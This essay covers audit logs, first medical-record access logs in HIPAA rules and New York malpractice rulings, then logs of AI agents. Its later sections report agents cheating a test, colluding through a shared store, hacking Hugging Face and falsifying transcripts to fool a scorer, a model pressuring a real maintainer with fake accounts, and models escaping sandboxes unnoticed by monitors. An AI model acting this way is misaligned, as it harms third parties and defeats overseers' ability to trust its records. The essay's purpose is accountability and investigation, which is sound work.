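The federal health privacy rules known as HIPAA require hospitals, other health organisations and their contractors to have mechanisms that "record and examine activity" in systems that hold electronic health information. This basic requirement, 45 CFR 164.312(b) in eCFR's *§ 164.312 Technical safeguards*, doesn't specify which fields to record or how long to keep them.

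For an access log to reveal misuse, someone has to examine the activity it records. CMS's *Detecting and Investigating Unauthorized Access to Electronic Health Records*, a case study from the agency that runs Medicare, describes how a scheme to disclose patients' information lasted three years because the hospital did not monitor its employees' access. Once officials became suspicious, the log helped them get guilty pleas. Neglecting the log can also lead to a lawsuit. In *Hurley v. Rochester Regional Health*, an appeals court let patients pursue a negligence claim that a health system had failed to safeguard their records or monitor access to them, according to New York Appellate Digest (2025).

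The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), the federal office that certifies record software, sets more detailed requirements. Under *Auditable events and tamper-resistance* (2024), the software must record when anyone switches the log on or off, unless no user can do so. Under official guidance, also called *Auditable events and tamper resistance*, the log should also include changes to users' privileges and enough detail to reconstruct the sequence of changes to a chart.

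The government nearly removed these requirements. In December 2025, it proposed cutting 34 of the 60 certification criteria, and the slides for the *HTI-5 Proposed Rule* (2026) list the criteria for audit logs and audit reports among them. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation* explains that officials thought software makers had widely adopted these features or HIPAA already required them. This was a weak argument for dropping the detailed requirements, because HIPAA's single sentence on the subject does not include them.

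ONC released its final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), in October. Landi (2026) reports in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* that ONC had significantly scaled back its plans. According to an investment newsletter article, *HHS Cut 14 Health IT Rules, Not 34* (Gayed, 2026), the final rule removed 14 criteria and kept every privacy and security requirement.

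### A note written after the collapse

Suppose a patient collapses on a ward at 10:40 and later sues. The doctor's note says that she examined him at 10:00 and found nothing alarming. The log shows:

| Time | User | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 09:52 | Nurse | Entered pulse and blood pressure |
| 11:15 | Doctor | Opened the chart |
| 11:17 | Doctor | Created a note |
| 11:24 | Doctor | Changed "time of examination" from 11:17 to 10:00 |
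| 11:26 | Doctor | Signed the note |

If the clock is right and the doctor was using her own account, she wrote the note 37 minutes after the collapse and entered the earlier time by hand. By then she knew what had happened to the patient, which may have affected what she remembered or chose to write. The note is therefore weaker evidence than one written at 10:05.

The log does not prove that she invented the examination. She may have examined him without touching a computer, then spent the next hour on an emergency. Software often fills in the current time, so a doctor who writes up her work late has to correct the time. JD Supra's *Plaintiffs Motion to Compel Production* describes a similar dispute after a twin died shortly before birth. The nurse said she had watched the fetal heart monitor throughout her eight-hour shift, while the mother remembered seeing her once or twice. The log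 showed the nurse made most of her entries at the end of the shift, which fits either account.

A late note is less suspicious if honest staff often write late. Suppose every invented note is late. If 60% of honest notes on this ward are late, lateness is only 1 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.7, times as likely for an invented note as for an honest one. If only 5% of honest notes are late, it is 20 times as likely. The hospital could estimate the usual delay from its own logs of undisputed notes.

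An expert reading the log needs to know what each action means in that version of the software. "Created" might mean when the doctor opened a blank note or when she first saved it. The expert also has to check the time zone, whether staff shared accounts, and whether other systems, such as the one for ordering tests, kept separate logs. A blood test the doctor ordered at 10:03 would support her story, and a colleague who saw her elsewhere at 10:00 would contradict it.

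A real case, *Zhvanetskiy v Sorokin* (2025), left even more uncertainty. An 87-year-old man told the Supreme Court in Kings County that his doctor had given him a spinal injection without telling him to go to hospital. The doctor had written in a note that the patient was reluctant to go. But he signed the note the following evening, after the patient had entered hospital, and nobody knew when he had created it. The judge left a jury to decide whom to believe. She also postponed until trial the patient's request to punish the defence for failing to keep and hand over the log.

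### How New York courts have ruled

Judges of the New York Supreme Court, which is a trial court, have disagreed for more than ten years about when a patient can obtain the access log.

*Gilbert v Highland Hosp* (2016), from the Supreme Court in Monroe County, concerned a woman who went to an emergency department with severe abdominal pain. The hospital sent her home after five or six hours with a diagnosis of constipation. She died the next day of a twisted bowel. Her estate alleged that no doctor had seen her, and the chart did not show whether the senior emergency doctor had reviewed her care.

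The hospital argued that the log would not show everything the doctor had done. The judge agreed but ordered the log disclosed, because it would show whether the doctor had opened the chart, and the estate's lawyers could ask about that. Who had received what information, and when, mattered to the case, so the estate did not have to claim that the chart was false.

The judge also quoted a commentator's overstated claim that nobody can erase the log or "escape the audit trail". The certification rules require software to record when someone disables the log, which implies that disabling it is possible.

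In *Vargas v. Lee* (2019), the Appellate Division, Second Department, heard the case of a man who had lost his leg below the knee after foot surgery. He wanted the access log for the 17 days from the operation. The trial court refused twice, although by the second time he had shown that the hospital had withheld part of his file. The hospital then supplied more than 1,400 pages and argued that the log would only duplicate them.

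The higher court ordered the hospital to produce the log. According to New York Appellate Digest's *AUDIT TRAIL, I.E., METADATA SHOWING WHO ACCESSED PLAINTIFF’S MEDICAL RECORDS* (2019), the court reasoned that the log was likely to contain information about the patient's care and would help his lawyers check whether the chart was complete and unaltered.

Three weeks later, the Supreme Court in New York County refused a similar request in *Punter v New York City Health & Hosps. Corp* (2019). The patient had developed pneumonia and sepsis after a caesarean and wanted to know whether staff had treated her in time. The hospital replied that the log showed when people had opened the record, not when they had seen her. The judge said the patient had to show, beyond conjecture, that the log held relevant information she could not get from the chart or questioning witnesses.

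The judge in *Punter* (2019) had relied on the trial ruling in *Vargas*, which the appeals court had just reversed. When the patient pointed this out, he reconsidered but refused her request again, because she had not alleged that the hospital had withheld or altered anything. Another division of the appeals court upheld the refusal in 2021.

The *Punter* test is too strict when the dispute is about whether anyone altered the chart. Patients may need the log to discover an alteration, but they have to show signs of one before they can get the log. The judge in *Gilbert* examined the log privately before ruling, much as American judges do with cockpit recordings. Private review would help in doubtful cases, although a judge might need an expert to explain the entries.

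Recent rulings mostly depend on how specific the patient's suspicions are. In *Banker v Scherl* (2025), the Supreme Court in New York County applied the *Punter* test but ordered production. The patient had identified missing consultations, changes made after records were supposedly final, and a scan report that described him as a woman.

The outcome of two appeals in 2026 depended on whether the court could believe a hospital's account of its own logs. In *Howira v. New York City Health and Hospital Corporation*, decided in May, the defendants had produced logs with a sworn statement that these were "the entire audit trail record", and the court upheld the refusal to order more. In *Harms v Lewis* (2026), the Appellate Division, Fourth Department, had earlier accepted sworn statements that logs were no longer available. Lawyers then questioned the people who had made those statements and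 learned that some of the data might still exist and that the witnesses did not fully understand how the hospital kept its logs. In April, the court upheld an order for disclosure. A sworn statement is therefore useful only if the person who signs it has checked the system.

### Burden and privilege

Hospitals also object that producing logs takes too much work. *Pandora's Box EMR's Audit Trail*, by Marshall Dennehey, a firm that defends hospitals, cites *Bentley v. Highlands Hospital*, a 2016 federal ruling in Kentucky that accepted this argument. The objection is much weaker when the request covers a limited period. In *De La Rosa v New York & Presbyt. Hosp* (2026), a widow wanted logs covering 37 days of hospital stays to find out what staff knew about her spouse's suicidal history and whether anyone had changed the records after the death. The Supreme Court in New York County decided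 that producing these logs was not an undue burden with modern records.

Another objection relies on peer-review privilege, which protects a hospital's confidential discussions of its own mistakes. Mid-Atlantic Health Law TOPICS (2016) describes a court that rejected this objection because the hospital had created the log in its ordinary business and because there was no evidence that the review committee had looked at it. Rieders Travis' *Medical Malpractice Audit Trail Electronic Medical Records* quotes a Pennsylvania ruling that found several other courts had rejected the same objection. This is the right result, because otherwise a hospital could hide ordinary evidence by giving it to a committee, and the committee's discussions can still stay confidential.

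A Kentucky court let a patient's side inspect a hospital's live record system. According to Bricker Graydon's *Kentucky court allows on-site inspection of electronic medical records in malpractice case*, the hospital argued that this would violate its software licence, copyright law and HIPAA, but the court disagreed. Inspection can matter because a printed chart often differs from what staff saw on screen. *Caution* (2016), an article for hospital risk managers, adds that the access log may contain evidence in the hospital's favour.

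### A log that nobody could read

A party who wins access to a log may still not get a usable one. While suing his doctor, Susie Chung, Robert Peck noticed that a later copy of his chart lacked at least three office visits that had been in an earlier one. In *Peck v Chung* (2025), the Supreme Court in New York County first told him to question witnesses before asking for the chart's access log. Nine days later, it ordered the doctor to produce the log.

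Chung's lawyers sent three PDF files. One was 192 pages of apparently random characters, and some timestamps were missing or read "NULL". Peck's expert found that the log for the whole chart showed 153 updates and two new diagnoses in the first 16 days of June 2023, while the log for individual notes showed none of them. She concluded that the omissions "cannot be accidental" and suggested that someone had manipulated the files.

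The court in *Peck v Chung* (2026) set out the defence's more ordinary explanation, that a paralegal had converted the files to PDF because she could not open one of them in its original format. This would explain the unreadable pages, but not necessarily the missing updates. Chung's lawyer said that any missing timestamps were already missing when the files arrived from CureMD, which supplied the record software.

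Chung said that she had tried and failed to get the data from CureMD herself, and that her contract gave the company ownership of the files its software produced. The judge ordered her lawyers to hand over the original files and CureMD to produce fuller logs, at the patient's expense. He did not decide whether anyone had altered the files. The expert was right to ask for the originals, but she was too quick to infer dishonesty from files that had passed through several hands.

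### What patients can see without suing

American patients have a right to their medical records, but no general right to a list of the employees who opened them. In 2011, the US health department proposed giving patients an access report that would have named these employees, but it never adopted the proposal.

European law gives people somewhat more. In *Pankki S* (C-579/21), decided in June 2023, a customer and former employee of a Finnish bank wanted to know who had looked up his data, when and why. The EU Court of Justice held that he was entitled to the dates and purposes. He was entitled to the names of employees who had acted on the bank's instructions only if he needed them to exercise his rights and the disclosure took account of the employees' rights. The same data protection law covers hospitals.

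This is a reasonable compromise when the purpose is accurate. But an employee who looks up a neighbour out of curiosity may record the purpose as "treatment", and the patient may recognise the problem only from the employee's name. Some countries, such as Estonia and Denmark, let patients see online who has looked at certain health records, so patients can notice a suspicious look-up without hiring a lawyer.

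### Checking logs against observed work

Researchers also use these logs to estimate how long doctors spend on particular tasks. Rule, Chiang and Hribar (2020) reviewed 85 such studies in *Using electronic health record audit logs to study clinical activity*. Only 19 had checked their results, nine of them by watching people work. The accuracy of the measurements varied.

Researchers who use access logs to estimate reading time have to decide what a gap between entries means. Suppose a doctor opens a note at 10:00 and scrolls at 10:02, and the log records nothing more until she closes it at 10:20. Researchers will count two minutes of reading if they treat any gap longer than five minutes as time away from the screen, but 20 if they allow gaps of up to 30 minutes. An expert witness who says that a doctor "spent two minutes on the chart" has made the same kind of choice and should have to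 explain it.

### What an agent log can be evidence of

A company may start logging an AI agent to catch intruders and password misuse. After an accident, people will use the same log to argue about whether the agent and its supervisors were careful. The designer can either record enough to help answer that question or keep a simpler security log and state clearly what it leaves out.

A better record is fairly easy to make for an AI agent. Suppose the log shows that an agent opened a contract before approving a payment. The software may have passed only the first ten pages to the model, while the payment limit was on page 14. If the log includes the exact text the model received, an investigator can see that the limit was missing. Even if that text included the limit, the log cannot prove that the model took it into account.

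The employee who approves the payment is more like the doctor. The log can show that the contract was on her screen for 40 seconds, but not that she read it, so its labels should describe only what the software detected, such as "displayed" and "clicked approve". A label such as "reviewed" would present a guess as evidence, which could protect a careless employee or blame one who never saw the important page.

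The log should also store the time of each event separately from the time someone recorded it, and the operator should save the definitions of the log's labels with every version of the software. Before the agent starts work, the operator could ask someone outside the team to reconstruct a test task from an exported log, since a court probably couldn't reconstruct events from a log that this person can't follow.

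## Testing the comparison: software agents acting at scale

An outsider can usually follow a test task done by one agent and recorded in one log. Real incidents can be far larger. In July 2026, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents exchanged messages during a test of their hacking skills, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Several assumptions behind flight recorders and audit trails did not hold in this incident.

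### One machine, one recorder

An aircraft carries its recorders, so investigators who recover them have most of the data about the flight. The Hugging Face attack involved systems at four companies or more, and each agent had its own transcript.

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which each agent has to break into a program through a specified flaw. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. Some were probably impossible. OpenAI had meant the agents to work alone and offline. But agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some discovered they could leave one another messages in a shared software store. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how OpenAI would score the test, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt,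 2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

At first, OpenAI and Hugging Face each held part of the evidence without knowing they were investigating the same attack. Hugging Face announced a break-in on 16 July. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face passwords and access keys among files its agents had stored with another company. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them and had found the name of an OpenAI server during its own investigation.

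Shared identifiers like those on US share orders would make such matches easier, but only on channels the operator knows about. On the agents' message board, anyone could post under any name, and one agent accidentally posted as another. Some agents then began signing their messages with cryptographic keys, but they signed only 429 of about 63,000.

Wijk and colleagues therefore matched messages to transcripts by their content. They searched for the action that produced each message in a random sample of 100, and estimated that the agents in their transcripts had written well over 95% of the messages. Separate logs can thus replace a single recorder if one investigator can get them all.

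The investigator needs all the logs because agents delegate work to one another. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work from the same coordinating agent, directly or through other agents. The log of the last agent in such a chain would show what it did, but might not show who planned it.

When a company uses another company's model, each party may have too little evidence to explain a failure on its own. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) imagine a financial firm whose AI assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The firm has the logs and the assistant's instructions, so it can look for a corrupted document or a hidden command. The model's supplier can check whether someone poisoned the training data. A regulator may see only what the assistant told its clients, and has to ask the other two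 for the rest. A recorder held by the financial firm would not help anyone rule out poisoned training data.

Copying also helps investigators. Nearly all the agents ran on one of two models, and more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board when the attack began soon joined the attack. Two copies of a model are likely to make similar mistakes, unlike two crews flying the same type of aircraft, so a close study of a few agents can explain much of what the others did.

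### Few accidents, many investigators

Fatal airline crashes are rare enough for a team to spend months on one recording. The agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. At 30 seconds each, one person would need

70,000 × 30 ÷ 3,600 ≈ 583 hours

to read them, or nearly 15 working weeks.

The three investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices, too little time to read all the evidence. Besides the messages, Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts, which made up the larger part of the evidence. Many were several million tokens long. Even if the average were only one million, reading them all at 250 words a minute would take about 65,000 hours, or more than 30 years of full-time work.

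The investigators gave most of the reading to AI agents, using about $400,000 in computing credits from OpenAI. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators could check only parts of it. One agent left out a large amount of data from a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third reported that an attacking agent had submitted malicious code under an innocent description, but did not make clear that this was deceptive.

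The automated readers also had something like a conflict of interest, because they ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, as did about 5% of the agents in the incident. Wijk and colleagues noticed that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They did not catch it lying, but were not confident they would have noticed if it had.

An investigator can reduce this risk by using models from another developer and by planting known examples of misconduct in the transcripts to see how many the models find. People should also read a random sample of the transcripts that the software considered harmless. If the software clears 1,200 transcripts and people find nothing wrong in a random sample of 60, they can be about 95% confident that it missed problems in fewer than 5% of the 1,200, which could still be nearly 60 transcripts. Sampling is therefore useful for detecting common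 errors but is likely to miss a single serious act by one agent. Tracing back from the damage is a better way to find such an act.

A search can also miss incidents because it leaves out some transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts for cases where its models had broken into real systems during tests. The search found three incidents but left out a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. Anthropic discovered the omission while gathering transcripts for METR. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for simple signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had its model Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. The second search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

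This two-stage method makes a huge archive manageable because the first scan, which takes little compute, removed 98% of the transcripts. Its weakness is that Claude never reads anything the first scan misses.

Someone also has to act on what they find. On 27 June, two weeks before the breach, OpenAI's staff traced a security alert to agents using the software store as a message board. The staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped.

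### A record that its subject cannot change

Pilots can switch off a recorder but cannot edit what it has already stored. OpenAI's agents tried to edit stored records. Wijk and colleagues found deliberately falsified entries in at least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7%. At least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering, and estimates under a looser definition were around 50%.

OpenAI is more reassuring, reporting that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its automated graders and monitors see. Both accounts could be true if they refer to different logs. If they refer to the same logs, Wijk and colleagues are more convincing because they give a count and describe a specific false entry.

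The falsified entries that Wijk and colleagues found were small experiments and easy to recognise, and the transcripts showed the preparations for them. More skilful tampering would be harder to detect, so the absence of known cases is only weak evidence that none occurred. The researchers also saw no agent succeed in deleting entries afterwards.

In the cases Wijk and colleagues saw, the agents wrote in their reasoning about fooling an automated scorer, not about hiding from people. They expected the scorer to read their transcripts, but OpenAI was not using one that did.

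Moving the log out of the agents' reach protects it only if the operator copies entries as events happen. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, one day after agents gained administrator access to the system that held it. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that agents changed the board significantly, but they could not rule it out. Copies made every minute would have shown whether the agents had changed it.

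In response to the incident, *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) proposes storing hashes of important events outside the agents' environment. Brömme acknowledges that hashes cannot show that an entry was true or that the log is complete, and has not tested the design's performance or security.

Detecting false entries requires a second source, as with tachographs. Hugging Face's records would normally be a good choice, but the agents had broken into its systems too. Network traffic may be safer. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident that month. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team discovered what the agents had been doing only after noticing unusual data transfers leaving its systems.

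### Words that reveal what the operator was thinking

A cockpit recording contains what the pilots said, which may help explain why they acted. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they act, and OpenAI's agents were often frank in theirs. Their reasoning showed that they knew the attack was outside the rules of the test and joined because they thought it would help the group cheat.

Such reasoning may become less informative. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make models monitorable are weakening, including their need to write down their reasoning to solve hard problems. A Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), says that, without any written working, GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about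 six minutes. An agent with this ability could plan a good deal without any of it appearing in its log.

The same report says that recent models are also better at leaving a particular subject out of their reasoning when researchers tell them to. This is still hard for them when the reasoning runs to tens of thousands of words. The tests do not show how often models do this without being told.

In May 2026, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues) used 25 expert interviews and other evidence to assess how the oversight of AI was likely to change. Seven months later, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that some of the changes were happening faster than they had expected.

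Recorded reasoning can also mislead. In UK AISI's incident, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project, and repeatedly wrote that the project's maintainer was simulated. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model gave many invalid arguments for this belief. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained an instruction file for AI coding assistants, but a human programmer who uses such an assistant would have the same file.

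They call this "motivated reasoning", meaning that the model reached whatever conclusion would let it continue. They add that a monitor Anthropic uses to review transcripts would probably have accepted the excuse. OpenAI, by contrast, says the monitor it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI has since studied that attack in detail, so its monitor may do less well on an unfamiliar one.

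Without the reasoning, a monitor has to rely on the agent's actions, and this is becoming harder too. In another UK AISI test, models tried to escape from simulated sandboxes (closed environments meant to contain them) while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts by Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try, so the model escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught almost all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

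*Suspicious Minds* (Winter, 2026) argues that AI that nobody can monitor undermines accountability. This is a serious concern when responsibility depends on what the model was trying to do, but often it does not. If an agent cancels the only visit to fix a leaking pipe, the tenant can show what the agent did and what damage followed without knowing what it was thinking. Air crash investigators have never had access to a pilot's thoughts either. Designers of agent logs should keep the agent's written reasoning as a clue, but make sure the log is useful without it.

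### Recording that leaves behaviour unchanged

Recording an instrument's readings does not change them, but people may behave differently when they are recorded. Nobody seems to have measured how much pilots censor themselves near a microphone. Agents can also respond to being recorded. OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with their transcripts because they had concluded from a research paper about ExploitGym that a scorer would check them.

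Training can also make logs misleading. Suppose a developer uses a monitor to read a model's reasoning during training, and lowers the model's score whenever the monitor finds a plan to cheat. The model can raise its score either by no longer cheating or by no longer writing about it. If leaving the plans out is easier to learn, later logs will contain fewer of them even though the model still cheats.

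OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its successes, can increase the model's control over its written reasoning. Training on text from other models, which might include old agent logs, can have the same effect. The researchers measured how well models could control their reasoning, which is an imperfect guide to whether they would use that control to hide something.

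Avoiding this kind of training may help. Wijk and colleagues noticed that the agents that wanted to falsify their actions showed no interest in falsifying their reasoning, although a scorer with the full transcript could have read both. The investigators suggest this may be because OpenAI tries not to train its models on their written reasoning, but they are not sure, and one incident is not enough to establish the cause.

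A rule to keep a model's reasoning informative has to apply to the model's developer, because a promise not to punish, which may reassure pilots, would have no effect on a model. The rule should bar the developer from using the written reasoning in an agent's log to score the model during training. The developer could still read that reasoning to find out what went wrong, then fix the faulty task or reward the model for better actions.

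The rule has a drawback: the reasoning may be the earliest sign of a problem, and the developer would have to give up the most direct way of correcting it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) warns that the ability to learn from written reasoning may be fragile, and recommends that developers consider how their decisions affect it. A flat ban may be too strict for simple chatbots, but it seems justified for agents that can make payments or change other people's systems, because an investigator will need reasoning that the model has not been trained to tidy up.

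Developers should also measure how well each new model can leave things out of its reasoning and publish the result. An investigator could then judge how much weight to give a log in which the model never mentions a motive.

### An independent body that opens the box

After a US air crash, the NTSB takes the recorders. AI seems to have no equivalent permanent body with the legal power to take an agent's logs and explain an accident. No such body took part in the two investigations from July 2026.

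OpenAI invited the outside investigators, who refused payment and found the staff helpful and open. But the two sides agreed in advance on seven questions, which did not include how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how its training had produced the behaviour. OpenAI could remove any information that was not already public. The investigators' private report quoted over 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed them to publish 30 and paraphrase others.

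OpenAI also chose which data the investigators saw. It first gave them about 285 transcripts, which its staff had found by searching for signs of the break-in. After the investigators pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back and gave them 1,196 transcripts from a broader search, including some they already had, and they had to revise and expand their report substantially. Without that invitation, the public would have had a less complete account.

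Wijk and colleagues also knew that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders. They say this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions. The NTSB, too, works with companies that have an interest in the result, but it does not need their permission to investigate.

UK AISI is a government body, but in this incident it was the operator, because its staff set up the test and connected it to the internet. It investigated alongside Anthropic, which made the model. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives Anthropic's separate analysis. UK AISI is also giving the transcripts to METR for an independent review. These steps go further than most operators would, but they are voluntary.

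METR had earlier said that an independent investigation of an AI incident should cover, among other things, whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the problem. The investigation at OpenAI covered none of these three. Brömme notes that EU law already requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents, generally within 15 days. A report gives the regulator the company's understanding of what happened, which is much less useful than the log.

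Dehghantanha and Homayoun point out that model suppliers have no standard way to disclose evidence to outsiders. Agreeing on one would be a sensible first step, because even a powerful investigator would lose time if every supplier's files were different. An investigating body would also need the right to choose which transcripts to examine, because the cases at OpenAI and Anthropic both suggest that a company's first selection is likely to leave out something important.

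### Cheap storage and the chance to replay

In some ways, agents are easier to investigate than aircraft. Their logs don't need armour, and text takes up little space. Even if the 1,300 transcripts from OpenAI averaged ten million tokens each, at about four bytes per token they would total 52 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick.

The greater advantage with agents is that investigators can come close to replaying an incident with one detail changed, which is impossible with a pilot who died in a crash. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) presents a series of such experiments on Mythos 5.

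In the original test, the model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. It exceeded the test's limits in nine of 43 runs. In the worst run, it submitted the malicious code and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. He rejected the code, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, and UK AISI found no resulting harm. The obvious explanation was that the model had mistaken a real person for part of the exercise.

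Järviniemi and colleagues tested this explanation in four steps:

1. They took the summary of earlier work that the model would have had just before it submitted the code. Long-running agents use such summaries to save space.
2. They added up to 16 pieces of information, which suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test.
3. They let the model continue from the edited summary. Another program, with no internet access, made up realistic responses from the tools.
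4. Separately, they asked the model whether an attack would be within the rules and whether it would harm anyone.

After about four additions, the model usually answered that the attack would break the rules and harm a real person. But it attacked in every run, even with all 16 additions. The researchers then added a section that explicitly told it not to attack, and it still attacked in three of 25 runs (12%). With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

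A simple mistake about the maintainer therefore cannot explain the behaviour. An investigator could not have established this from the original log alone, which contained the model's excuse but no way to find out what the model would have done without it.

The replays were inexact because the model worked from a summary instead of its full history, the tools' responses were invented, and a model can respond differently to the same input. A model may also realise that it is in a simulation, which is why the researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of these results. Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked, while six other models often did so in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. But Opus 5.5 also wrote more often that someone might be testing it, so its better conduct may be partly a response to the test. As models get better at recognising simulations, replays will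 become less reliable unless the simulations also improve.

Replaying an incident also requires the same version of the model. If investigators use a newer version, they can learn whether the problem persists, but not why the old one acted as it did. A company that rents its model may not know the model has changed, because suppliers sometimes update models without announcing it.

Safety can conflict with replay too. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on an unreleased research model, which OpenAI encrypted and moved to restricted storage after the incident. This was a reasonable precaution with a model that had just broken into another company, but it meant that Wijk and colleagues could not question the model. OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not either. Because OpenAI kept the model, it could still allow a replay.

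A supplier should keep every version of a model for as long as customers must keep the logs of agents that used it, so that investigators can run the version involved in a serious incident in an isolated system. They would also need the documents, instructions and tool descriptions the agent had at the time.

### Which features transfer

| Feature of the older records | Does it suit agents? | Reason or change needed |
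|---|---|---|
| Continuous recording | Transfers | Text is cheap to store |
| Checking the record against a second source | Transfers | The agents must not be able to reach the second source |
| Identifiers that link separate records | Transfers with changes | Investigators also have to match messages by content, because agents may use unapproved channels |
| Storage that the recorded party cannot alter | Transfers with changes | The operator must copy entries out at once and check that they were true when written |
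| Recording the operator's words | Transfers with changes | Written reasoning is a clue that may be missing or misleading |
| Limits on how people may use the record | Transfers with changes | The limits protect employees, and a separate rule keeps written reasoning out of training scores |
| An independent investigator | Transfers with changes | The investigator needs the power to choose transcripts and run the original model |
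| One protected box for each machine | Does not transfer | Many agents and companies hold parts of the evidence |
| A small team that reads the whole record | Does not transfer | Software has to do most of the reading, and people have to check it |
| Promising the operator leniency in return for candour | Does not transfer to the model | A model has no job or licence to protect |
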